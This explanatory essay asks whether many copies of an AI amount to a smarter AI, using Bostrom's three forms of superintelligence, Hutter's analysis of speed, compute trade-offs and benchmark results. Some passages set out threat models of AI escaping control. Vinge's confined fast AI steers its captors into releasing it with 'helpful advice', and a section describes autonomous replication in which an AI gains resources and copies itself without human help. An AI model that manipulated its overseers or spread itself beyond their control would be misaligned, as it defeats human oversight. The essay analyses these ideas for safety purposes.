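# Speed, collective and quality superintelligence: are many copies of an AI different from a smarter AI?

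## What are the three forms of superintelligence, and why apply them to AI replication?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms the best human minds across a wide range of thinking tasks, not just in a single specialty such as chess or arithmetic, where machines already win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In its third chapter, he noted that very different kinds of system could fit this description and distinguished three. A speed superintelligence thinks the way a human does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together achieve what no existing mind or organisation can. A quality superintelligence thinks better, roughly as a human thinks better than a chimpanzee. Bostrom acknowledged that superintelligence could be divided in other ways.

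A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies at once, all with the same weights. Copying adds running instances without changing the weights, while improvement produces different weights or a different design. AI systems may eventually both copy and improve themselves, and Bostrom's forms seem to distinguish the results. More copies would give a collective superintelligence, and better weights would give a quality superintelligence. Whether this works depends on what he meant by each form.

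### Thinking faster

Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain would. At ten thousand times biological speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of thinking in one working day.

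To such a mind, the physical world seems nearly still. Bostrom imagined a fast mind watching a friend's dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours. At ten thousand times speed, a one-metre fall, which takes about 0.45 seconds, would actually seem to last an hour and a quarter. Fast minds would therefore prefer digital work to physical work. Those that needed to talk often might move into the same building to reduce signal delays. With a millionfold speedup, a signal travelling round the globe at the speed of light would seem to take about as long as a jet flight does to a passenger today.

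This form does best at tasks with many steps where each step has to wait for the one before, because extra staff cannot shorten such tasks.

### Many minds

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, over many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Firms, academic disciplines and countries already have a milder version, collective intelligence. Bostrom set the threshold for the "super" version so high that neither a 50 per cent rise in world population nor a better format for academic conferences would meet it.

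MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population, would be a collective superintelligence. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, along with far more people of slightly lesser talent. The planet would produce new ideas and technologies very quickly, even though nobody on it is smarter than the smartest people on Earth.

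Bostrom set the bar for collective superintelligence relative to the early twenty-first century. He noted that world population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, so present-day humanity might come close to qualifying by Pleistocene standards. A collective superintelligence also doesn't have to be wise. He pictured an organisation that could run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but still neglected some risk to its own existence and collapsed.

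Groups are good at problems that divide into parts which people can work on at the same time and check separately. Bostrom's examples are building a space shuttle and running a hamburger chain. Groups also have an advantage in tasks that need many different skills or points of view. He named three ways to make a group more intelligent: add members, improve the members, or organise them better. (With tight enough integration, he thought, the group might even become a single mind.) The second way complicates any neat pairing of copying with the collective form, since a group can gain from better members as well as from more of them.

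### Thinking better

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", so a brilliant machine that needed a century per thought would not count. He conceded that the idea is murky because nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range, so he explained it by looking at less capable minds.

Bostrom first compares humans with other animals. Some large animals, such as elephants and whales, probably have more raw computing power than people do. Ants live in large, orderly societies, and humans have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively. None of these animals has complex language or makes long-term plans as humans do, whereas small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the distinctly human abilities in full. Neither computing power nor numbers explains this gap, and Bostrom attributes much of it to specific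 features of human brain architecture. He also uses the comparison to set a threshold for quality superintelligence, which must exceed human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence exceeds that of an elephant, a dolphin or a chimpanzee.

The other comparison is with people who lack one particular talent. Someone with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune but is otherwise normal. General intelligence does not make up for the missing ability, which seems to need its own brain circuitry. If so, there may be talents that no human has ever had, and a machine could gain enormously from having one, even with no more computing power than a human brain.

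Quality superintelligence is needed for problems whose parts are so interdependent that nobody can solve and verify one before the rest is in place. Some of these problems may require concepts too deep for humans to find or use. Bostrom gives an example from literature, asking whether an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. Nobody has tried, and the argument relies on readers finding it obvious that the answer is no. Most readers probably do, but a judgement about novels is weak evidence of how AI copies would divide up a problem in, say, chip design.

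*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, compares the three forms to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. It then questions whether the collective form belongs in the list, since having many members looks more like a means of becoming faster or managing harder tasks than a separate way of being better. This doubt seems right, and it matters for AI copies. "Speed" and "quality" describe how a system performs, while "collective" describes what it consists of. A system can fit more than one of these descriptions, and we can't tell how well it thinks just from knowing that it consists of a million copies.

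### The form that Bostrom first left out

Sixteen years before the book, Bostrom excluded groups from his definition of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including creative work in science, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community do not qualify, although they can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

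Bostrom's definition also allows a superintelligence to be an ensemble of networked computers, provided that the ensemble is an intellect. His essay uses "weak superintelligence" for a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster. In a 2005 postscript, he reserved "strong superintelligence" for a mind that is functionally superior as well as faster. He had therefore described the speed and quality forms early on, under other names, and the book added the collective form.

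The change makes no difference for actual companies, which fail the 1998 test because of what they are and the 2014 test because they do not perform well enough. *Are corporations superintelligent?*, an explainer on LessWrong, applies the later test and finds that corporations come closest to collective superintelligence but lack the speed and quality forms. No number of employees can write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move.

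MegaEarth is a superintelligence under the 2014 definition but not under the 1998 one, because it is no more an intellect than the scientific community is, and nobody could hold a conversation with it. Similarly, a very large group of AI copies, none of them smarter than a person, would count as a superintelligence under the 2014 definition if its joint output were high enough. Under the 1998 definition, someone would first have to show that the copies make up an intellect.

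### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compared the forms by distinguishing between a system's direct reach, meaning the tasks it can do itself, and its indirect reach, meaning the tasks it can accomplish by first building something else that can do them. For example, no human can multiply a million pairs of ten-digit numbers in a morning, but humans can build a computer that does.

Bostrom called the three forms equivalent "in a practically relevant sense" because each could in time develop the technology to create the others. In his terms, they have equal indirect reach. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, supposing that it eventually builds a superintelligence of any kind, but the three forms would develop the technology sooner.

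The three forms are harder to rank by direct reach, because the ranking depends on the size of each advantage. A system that thinks a million times faster than a human may outperform one that thinks only somewhat better. Bostrom wrote that quality superintelligence is "in some vague sense" the most capable form, because it could solve problems that the other two, for practical purposes, could not. He also thought there were probably some problems that an ordinary human-level collective of any size could not solve without first raising its own intelligence.

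That "unless" matters a good deal for claims such as that a million copies of some model could cure Alzheimer's disease. The copies might do the research themselves, or they might build a better model that does it. The claim is about direct reach in the first case and indirect reach in the second, and evidence for one may do little to support the other.

### Spreading

An AI system self-replicates when it makes more running copies of itself. Bostrom listed the ease of copying among the advantages of digital minds. A program can quickly fill all the available hardware with faithful duplicates, whereas a human child starts out helpless and remembers nothing its parents learned. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes the simplest form of self-replication, in which the AI puts a copy of its weights on another computer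 and the copy has the same knowledge and abilities.

Autonomous replication and adaptation is a more demanding notion, in which an AI system obtains resources, copies itself and copes with new obstacles, all without human help. Such a system would have to find money or computing power, set itself up on an unfamiliar machine, and carry on when an account closes or a server fails. It may adapt to an obstacle by trying a different plan, writing itself a new tool or keeping notes on what went wrong, all without any change to its weights. Adaptation counts as improvement only if it produces a lasting change that makes the system more capable.

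Economists have used "self-replicate" in a broader sense that includes making physical machines, not just copying a file. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes a passage in which Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek contrast two kinds of automation. If machines take over all production, they can self-replicate, and economic growth rises dramatically. If machines take over research and development, they can self-improve, which would speed up the transformation but might not bring it about alone. The passage is a useful precedent because it treats replication and improvement as separate processes with separate effects.

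### Getting smarter

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improvement making the next one easier or faster. People use the phrase in both a narrow and a broad sense.

In the narrow sense, a system rewrites its own thinking. Cunningham quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2007 about a "seed AI", a system built for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In the same year, Steve Omohundro described a self-improving AI as one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself for the better.

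In the broad sense of AI replication, AI systems do the work of AI researchers and produce a better model, which may well be a different one. In 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic described a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Clark separately called this the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" version, in which AI laboratories merely become more productive at a compounding rate.

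Lermen objects to this widening in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*. He argues that present AI systems have no special insight into their own workings. A model set to do AI research would mostly curate data, tune parameters and improve training environments, much as human researchers do. If it found its working memory too small for the job, it might have no idea how to enlarge it, because its own weights are a black box to it. A system that understood itself could make that change. By this standard, even Clark's "maximalist" version is a broad use of the term, because a system can design a successor without understanding itself.

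Lermen thinks direct self-modification has fast feedback and would very likely lead to a fast takeoff, a quick passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Automated research has slower feedback, though he still expects it to speed up AI development substantially. A system that understands how its own preferences are encoded might also keep them intact as it rewrites itself, whereas a system that trains a successor has to solve the problem human developers have now, which is how to give the new model the right goals.

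He has a good case about the phrase, but a weaker one about the idea behind it. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote about a machine that could design better machines, but did not mention it editing itself. His term "intelligence explosion" is the oldest entry in Cunningham's collection. Others have deliberately defended the broad picture. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, argued that automated research is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and that self-transforming agents have "no natural role in recursive improvement".

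The line between the senses is also blurry. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a question on a discussion forum, proposes an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers replace human ones and build better AI, and a "hard" kind, in which a system changes its own architecture while keeping all its memories and goals. One commenter asked how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor. The questioner answered that nothing stored in the old weights may be lost. Another commenter said it was all a continuum and pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which by some accounts writes most of the code for its own improvements.

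The broad sense is more useful for a comparison with copying because it describes what AI companies are trying to do. It also gives copies a role, since a thousand of them could share the work of automated research, while a machine that edits its own mind has no obvious need for copies.

### Sorting copying and self-improvement

Preventing an AI from spreading takes different precautions from preventing it from getting smarter. To stop it from spreading, people have to guard its weights and monitor computing power. Stopping its improvement requires control over research and training, which can go on inside a single well-guarded building. Warnings about AI slipping out of human control can treat the two as one danger because both end with a system that people can no longer stop. The summary of Ngo's argument lists replication and recursive improvement together among the ways AI could come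 to surpass humans.

The technical literature also mixes the two. One milestone in Cunningham's collection, from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, is AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. That is 900 times as much thinking per researcher, all from numbers and speed, with no gain in quality. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett describe a loop in which AI researchers improve the efficiency of their own algorithms, which lets the same computers run even more copies of them.

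Bostrom's forms suggest a way to pull these strands apart.

| Process | What changes | Form of superintelligence it would yield |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The number of running copies; the weights stay the same | Collective |
| Self-improvement | The weights or the design | Quality |
| No obvious process | How fast each copy thinks | Speed |

This sorting applies Bostrom's terms, but he did not propose it. The top row has the strongest precedent. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) argued that anyone who trains one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the general abilities of a human, will have strong reasons to copy it many times to get more work out of it. He called the resulting group a "collective AGI", choosing the word "collective" to match Bostrom's usage. But his term sets no threshold, so a dozen cooperating copies count as a collective AGI even though they would fall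 far short of MegaEarth.

The second row is a looser match. Self-improvement can raise collective intelligence as well as quality, because better weights can make every member of a group more capable, which is one of Bostrom's three ways to raise collective intelligence. An improvement can also be too small to amount to quality superintelligence. A model that gets slightly better at programming has improved, but by far less than the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

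Of the three forms, speed fits the distinction between copying and self-improvement worst. A copy can think faster because somebody bought better chips, in which case the system has neither copied nor improved itself. It can also think faster because a redesign made it more efficient, which does look like self-improvement, although its thoughts may be the same as before. In the 1998 essay, Bostrom supposed that all work on AI software stopped while processors kept doubling in speed every eighteen months, and wrote that the AIs "would still get smarter".

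## Is a faster mind a smarter mind?

Bostrom's view that AIs "would still get smarter" on faster processors is hard to reconcile with a thought experiment from five years earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight.

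Vinge had discussed speed in an argument about whether a superhuman AI could be safely confined. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the captors' time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few such years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release. He called this fast-thinking form "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speeding up a human-equivalent mind, though he found it hard to say what. He added in an aside that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" and then run fast might be different. On this view, a mind's wiring determines what it can do, and speed lets it do more of that in the same time.

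The example is persuasive partly because a dog has no language in which to store a half-finished thought, so its thousandth year would start roughly where its first did. Humans can write things down, and over the last thousand years they produced calculus and the germ theory of disease with brains that had hardly changed, though this was the work of many people rather than one long-lived mind. The dog is good evidence that speed alone won't make every mind smarter, but much weaker evidence about a mind that can build on its own written work, as an AI copy can.

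In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers separated speed from intelligence more formally. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, while in a speed explosion, each designs a faster one. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs take over the work, getting faster but no better at thinking. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times sum to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which point speed has, in theory, passed every finite limit.

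Chalmers called the speed and intelligence explosions logically independent, but said they would work well together. If each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite limit within the same four years, or go as far as physics allows. He credited the speed argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and mentioned in a footnote that Solomonoff had also discussed a "population explosion" of artificial researchers.

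He made clear that his separation of speed from intelligence is an assumption. He chose not to count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. This is a sensible way to define the word "intelligence", but it gives a sceptic no reason to believe that quality is more than a great deal of speed.

### What a slow mind can do in principle

The sceptic starts from a basic result in computer science, that a person with a pencil, enough paper and a list of simple instructions can carry out any computation that a computer can. If a brilliant machine's thinking is a computation, a patient clerk could work through the same steps and reach the same answer. The machine's only advantages over the clerk would then be speed and memory.

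In practice, a clerk working by hand would be far slower than a computer at running a language model. If the model needs 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, a clerk doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years per token. The clerk would also first have to copy out about a hundred billion weights. This difference in speed is why Bostrom's claim for quality superintelligence needed the words "for practical purposes".

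Chess gives the sceptic a better example. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) pointed out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that we already know how to play chess perfectly, by following every possible line of play to the end of the game and choosing the best. A short program with no grasp of strategy can do this, but no existing computer could finish the search. On a fast enough computer, the program would beat every grandmaster, so in chess at least, computation can completely replace understanding.

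One problem with extending this to minds in general is that the argument covers only minds that can follow written instructions reliably. A dog can't, so the argument doesn't apply to it, and Vinge's example still holds. The argument does apply to humans and to AI models that can write and run programs.

The other problem is that the clerk needs the instructions. Someone who works through a chess program by hand may produce excellent moves without learning any chess, because the skill is in the program, which somebody had to find. A fast but unimaginative mind could try every possible program, but the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit of length. At 300 bits, about 40 characters of text, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ candidates, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A mind that goes almost directly to a good method has an advantage that no realistic speedup can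 match. It seems reasonable to call that advantage quality, even if an infinitely fast computer would not need it.

### Speeding up the thinker, the world, or both

Hutter wrote his paper as a supplement to Chalmers's and asked what would change if computers became faster without limit. He pictured an agent that receives information from an environment and acts on it. Someone could speed up the agent, the environment, or both.

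If the agent takes 1,000 steps of thought and receives ten observations a second, it has 100 steps for each observation. If both rates increase tenfold, it takes 10,000 steps and receives 100 observations a second, so it still has 100 steps for each. It sees the same things in the same order and makes the same decisions, and nobody could detect the change without an outside clock. Hutter applied this to a society of simulated people whose world speeds up along with them. They would notice no change in themselves, and if they could see the real world, the people outside would seem slower but no less intelligent.

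If only the environment becomes ten times faster, the effect on the agent is the same as being slowed down. Hutter didn't think this would necessarily make the agent dumber. It receives more information for each action it takes, so it can make better-informed decisions as long as it has enough computation to process that information. He compared this to working with colleagues who take a very long time to reply. If they sped up, you would get more done.

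If the agent becomes ten times faster but its environment does not, it has 1,000 steps for each observation, so it can think longer about each one. Hutter expected this to produce better decisions, and noted that the agent would look more intelligent from the environment's side. He also suspected a limit, because there may be only so much to learn from a fixed amount of information. A biologist who thinks a thousand times faster can design a better experiment and learn more from the result, but the cells still take days to grow.

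This mostly settles the disagreement between Bostrom and Chalmers. Faster processors improve an AI's decisions when the AI uses them to think more between events, but not when its whole world speeds up too. Vinge's prisoner has more time to think between events because the captors stay slow, and so does almost any AI that deals with people.

Vinge's dog is also in the first position, but gains nothing. Hutter explains that extra computation helps only if the agent's way of deciding uses it well. Some algorithms keep improving the longer they run, and on simple, well-defined problems a few reach the best possible answer. On more realistic problems, especially those that involve learning, many level off below it. Hutter concluded that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. The levelling off still suggests a rough one, past which a mind can improve only with a better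 method.

### Thinking faster and thinking longer

Thinking faster means taking more steps per second, while thinking longer means taking more steps before answering. Running a language model on better chips makes it think faster but doesn't change what it writes, apart from some randomness in how it picks words. Letting the model think longer can change the answer, because it writes out more reasoning, tries other approaches and checks its work. AI companies offer this as a setting, often called "effort". Researchers call the computation a trained model uses on a task "test-time compute".

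Grok 4.6, a model SpaceXAI released in August 2026, has four such settings. The table combines measurements from two sources. *Grok 4.6 vs K2-V2*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the score on an index of ten tests and the tokens, time and cost per index task. ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) gives the scores on two sets of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case.

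| Effort | Index score | Tokens per task | Tokens per second | Seconds per task | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 10,000 | 56 | 188 | $0.48 | 74.8% | 27.6% |
| Medium | 43 | 28,000 | 59 | 513 | $1.50 | 87.5% | 61.3% |
| High | 44 | 36,000 | 60 | 601 | $1.86 | 87.0% | 65.1% |
| Extra high | 44 | 38,000 | 57 | 672 | $2.32 | 87.0% | 67.1% |

The model's speed hardly varies between settings, so the gains come from thinking longer. Going from low to medium nearly triples the number of tokens, adds eight points to the index and more than doubles the score on ARC-AGI-2. After that, the index and ARC-AGI-1 are flat, and ARC-AGI-2 rises slowly. Extra high uses only about a third more tokens than medium, so these figures don't prove that there is a hard ceiling or show what ten times more tokens would do. Still, the model failed more than 20 of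 the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at all four settings. It solved a few others at a lower setting but not at the highest, so differences of a point or two may be luck.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at about $200 per task and 88 per cent at about $20,000. The hundredfold increase in spending raised the score by 12 points, and it may have paid for parallel attempts by several copies as well as for longer thinking. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 scored 87.5 per cent on the same private set of puzzles for 30 cents per task. Cheaper computing explains some of the fall in price, and developers have had time to train on puzzles of this kind. But the earlier model needed a huge amount of computation to reach a similar score, so in this case at least, better weights and more computation were partly interchangeable.

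Extra thinking time and a smarter model are not always interchangeable at any price that people would pay. K2-V2, a model with 70 billion weights that the Institute of Foundation Models released in December 2025, scores 7, 9 and 10 on Artificial Analysis's index as its effort goes from low to high. Grok 4.6 scores 35 at its lowest setting. Of the figures here, these come closest to Vinge's example of the dog, though the case is milder because K2-V2 gets far less thinking time, even at its highest setting, than the dog's thousand years.

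Under a deadline, a faster model can take more steps before it has to answer. If Grok 4.6 has to finish a typical index task in a little over three minutes, it has to run at low effort, which scores 35. If new chips ran the same model 2.7 times as fast, medium effort would fit into the same time and the score would be 43. At 3.6 times the speed, extra high effort would fit too, but it would add only one more point. Most of the benefit comes from the first part of the speedup, as one would expect if Hutter is right to suspect a limit.

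Without a deadline, the speedup saves only time, as a small discrepancy in the measurements shows. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* lists the high setting at 53 tokens a second instead of 60. The model still does the same amount of thinking, 36,000 tokens per task, but takes 680 seconds instead of 601.

### Dividing up a fixed amount of computing power

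Anyone with a limited stock of chips has to choose between more copies, faster copies and a bigger model. A simple identity describes the choice:

**computation per second = copies × tokens per second per copy × computation per token**

Suppose the chips can carry out 10¹⁸ operations a second, about the theoretical maximum of a thousand Nvidia H100s, and the model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. All copies together could then produce five million tokens a second. The owner could run 50,000 copies at 100 tokens a second or 5,000 copies at 1,000. A model that needs ten times as much computation per token would produce half a million tokens a second in total, enough for 5,000 copies at 100 each.

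| Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Operations per token | Tokens per copy in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 60,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 600,000 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2 × 10¹² | 60,000 |

The owner can run the smaller model as many slow copies or fewer fast ones and get the same total output. The choice makes little difference if the work is answering 50,000 unrelated letters, but it makes a large difference for a chain of reasoning ten million tokens long in which every step depends on the one before. A copy running at 100 tokens a second needs about 28 hours for that chain, and the other 49,999 copies can't shorten it. A copy running at 1,000 tokens a second needs less than three hours. The bigger model also runs at 100 tokens a second, but it might need fewer steps or solve a problem that the smaller model never would.

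Hutter considered a similar choice for his society of simulated people. He argued that if all new computing power goes into adding inhabitants, each one's intelligence stays limited, even with better algorithms, because each still has only a limited amount of computation. The larger society could still make more inventions per year.

Of the three factors, the number of copies resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence and tokens per second resembles his speed superintelligence. Computation per token is a poor match for quality superintelligence, because a better-trained model can use less of it than a worse one. Replacing a model's weights with better ones of the same size would improve the model without changing anything in the identity.

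Operators of real computers also can't trade speed for copies so freely. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it runs much more efficiently when each fetch serves many copies at once. With fewer, faster copies, each fetch serves fewer of them, so 5,000 copies at 1,000 tokens a second would usually need more hardware than 50,000 at 100. Delays in moving data between chips also limit how fast a copy can run. Running many copies takes more memory, because each needs room for the text it is working on, and long texts raise the computation per token. The identity also assumes that every copy is always busy, but real ones wait for programs to run, web pages to load and people to reply.

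### Quality has no agreed unit

"Ten times as many" and "ten times as fast" have definite meanings, at least for copies of one model, because we can count the copies and time their tokens. Speed is harder to compare between different models, since a token from one may contain more thought than a token from another. Nobody knows what "ten times as smart" would mean. When Chalmers described generations of AI that were each 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, he explicitly made the simplifying assumption that a scale of intelligence exists.

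Hutter's candidate measure of intelligence, from his earlier work, gives every agent a score between zero and one. The score is the agent's expected performance averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. Because the scale has a maximum, at face value it would rule out an unlimited explosion of intelligence.

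Whether there is an intelligence explosion also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, as Hutter showed with chess. If perfect play has intelligence I = 1 and successive programs reach 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the improvements shrink fast. Measured by 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000. Both scales rank the programs in the same order, but only the second shows an explosion. Hutter thought the original scale more natural for chess. He added that a tiny lead on it might still decide which agent survives in a society of near-perfect competitors, much as a split second decides a race.

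In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in many environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, so to get one number, someone has to decide which ones matter and by how much. A system might have an intelligence of 3.56 under one weighting and a very different score under another that is about as plausible. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would have, which makes the score depend even more on how goals and environments are weighted.

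Grok 4.6 illustrates both points. It scored 61 on the version of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) was using when it reported on the model in August. On a later version it scores 44 at its high setting, because the firm had changed the tests. Its strengths are also uneven. At extra high effort it scored 87 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 67.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize measured only 2.11 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which puts the model into interactive environments. An average of the three would depend almost entirely on the weight given to each test.

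Bostrom's threshold for quality superintelligence is hard to apply because, without a scale for intelligence, nobody can measure the human lead over other animals or a machine's lead over humans. Hutter was still confident, as most people would be, that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, though he couldn't say exactly why.

We can sometimes compare models without a scale of intelligence. We can fix the time and computation that a single copy gets, which defines its per-copy ability, and list the tasks it completes. If a new model completes every task the old one did and more, it ranks higher whatever weight each task gets. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will ever surpass humans in this way. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as human minds are built differently from AI.

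## How much do extra copies add if the model stays the same?

Running more copies of a model does not change its per-copy ability, but it can raise group ability, meaning what a set of copies can do together. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that better chips, growing investment and more efficient algorithms together multiply the effective supply of computing power by about ten each year. Another decade of growth at that rate would allow ten billion copies for every one running today.

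They admit that the estimate is very uncertain, so they also give a more cautious one, in which the cost of running a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year. A job that costs a billion dollars today would then cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. They think this could turn a lot of mental work into a cheap commodity even if the best models stopped improving. They also think that some abilities are beyond any current model or group of agents, even on a very large budget. (An agent is a copy of a model that can take actions, such as running code or searching the web, as well as write text.)

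The benefit of extra copies depends on how they combine their work. They can all attempt the same problem, vote on an answer, or split a job.

### Many attempts at one problem

If one copy solves a problem with probability p, and k copies attempt it independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

where (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. With p = 0.01, a single copy will almost certainly fail, but 100 copies have a 63 per cent chance of producing a solution, and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. With p = 0.0001, 100 copies have only a 1 per cent chance, and it takes about 10,000 to get back to 63 per cent. With p = 0, extra copies are useless.

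A language model picks its words partly at random, so p is rarely exactly zero. But if a model could find a proof only by luck, its p is zero for practical purposes, as it is for the unimaginative mind that tries every possible program.

The formula gives the chance that at least one answer is correct, but someone still has to identify it. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and one in a hundred wrong ones. If p = 0.01, about as many wrong answers as right ones will pass, so an answer that passes has only about a 50 per cent chance of being right. Running more copies makes it more likely that some answer passes, but doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be right. Nobody has a checker even that accurate for a ten-year business plan.

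The value of p also varies from problem to problem. Suppose a model scores 10 per cent on a test at its first try. It might have a 10 per cent chance on every problem, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve almost all of them. Or it might only ever solve the same tenth of the problems, in which case 100 attempts would add nothing. Because copies share their weights, they also share their blind spots, so we should expect real models to fall somewhere between these two cases.

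Two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, fit this expectation. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the model's results on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems, four of which were the same, so together they solved eight. If the model had had the same one-in-eight chance on every problem, the two runs should have solved about 11 between them, with at most one or two in common. The comparison is imperfect because one run used OpenAI's web app and the other used Epoch AI's own software.

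### The Erdős problems

A newer test gives more detail about what repetition adds. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered both significant and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gave five AI models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time per attempt. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, so a correct answer was easy to recognise.

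OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same pre-release version of Astra, bringing its total to five. The table from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows the results across all attempts.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
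| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | – |

The extra attempts that raised the number of solutions from two to five also had larger budgets and varied set-ups. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so none of those runs would have succeeded under the original limit. Longer thinking may therefore explain the gain at least as well as repetition does. A single attempt may also have involved several copies, because Epoch AI's software lets the model hand parts of its work to subagents.

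The successes are also very unevenly spread. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, had mixed results on three others, and failed in all 172 attempts at the other 63. Trying again could therefore help only on the three problems with mixed results.

Astra might still solve some of the other problems with more attempts, because those 172 failures are compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1.7 per cent. If it had a 1 per cent chance on each of the 63, then 100 attempts at every one would solve about 40 of them, but they would solve none if its chance was effectively zero. Those 6,300 attempts would cost over $6 million, since the attempts so far cost more than $1,000 each on average. Epoch AI suggests a more systematic test of how the number of solutions grows with the budget and with the number of attempts.

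By 29 October 2026, the number of solved problems had risen to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. So about a dozen of the problems that Astra had failed to solve were solvable, but we can't tell from the count alone whether a better model or more computation was responsible.

### Taking a vote

When nobody can check the answers, the copies can vote. If 101 copies answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time.

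Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, however. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging n such votes removes only as much random error as averaging

**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

independent votes. With 100 copies and ρ = 0.2, this comes to 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. A thousand copies still count as slightly less than five, and no number of copies gets past five, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. A majority of five independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time is right 68 per cent of the time, a long way below 98. (The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide to majorities.)

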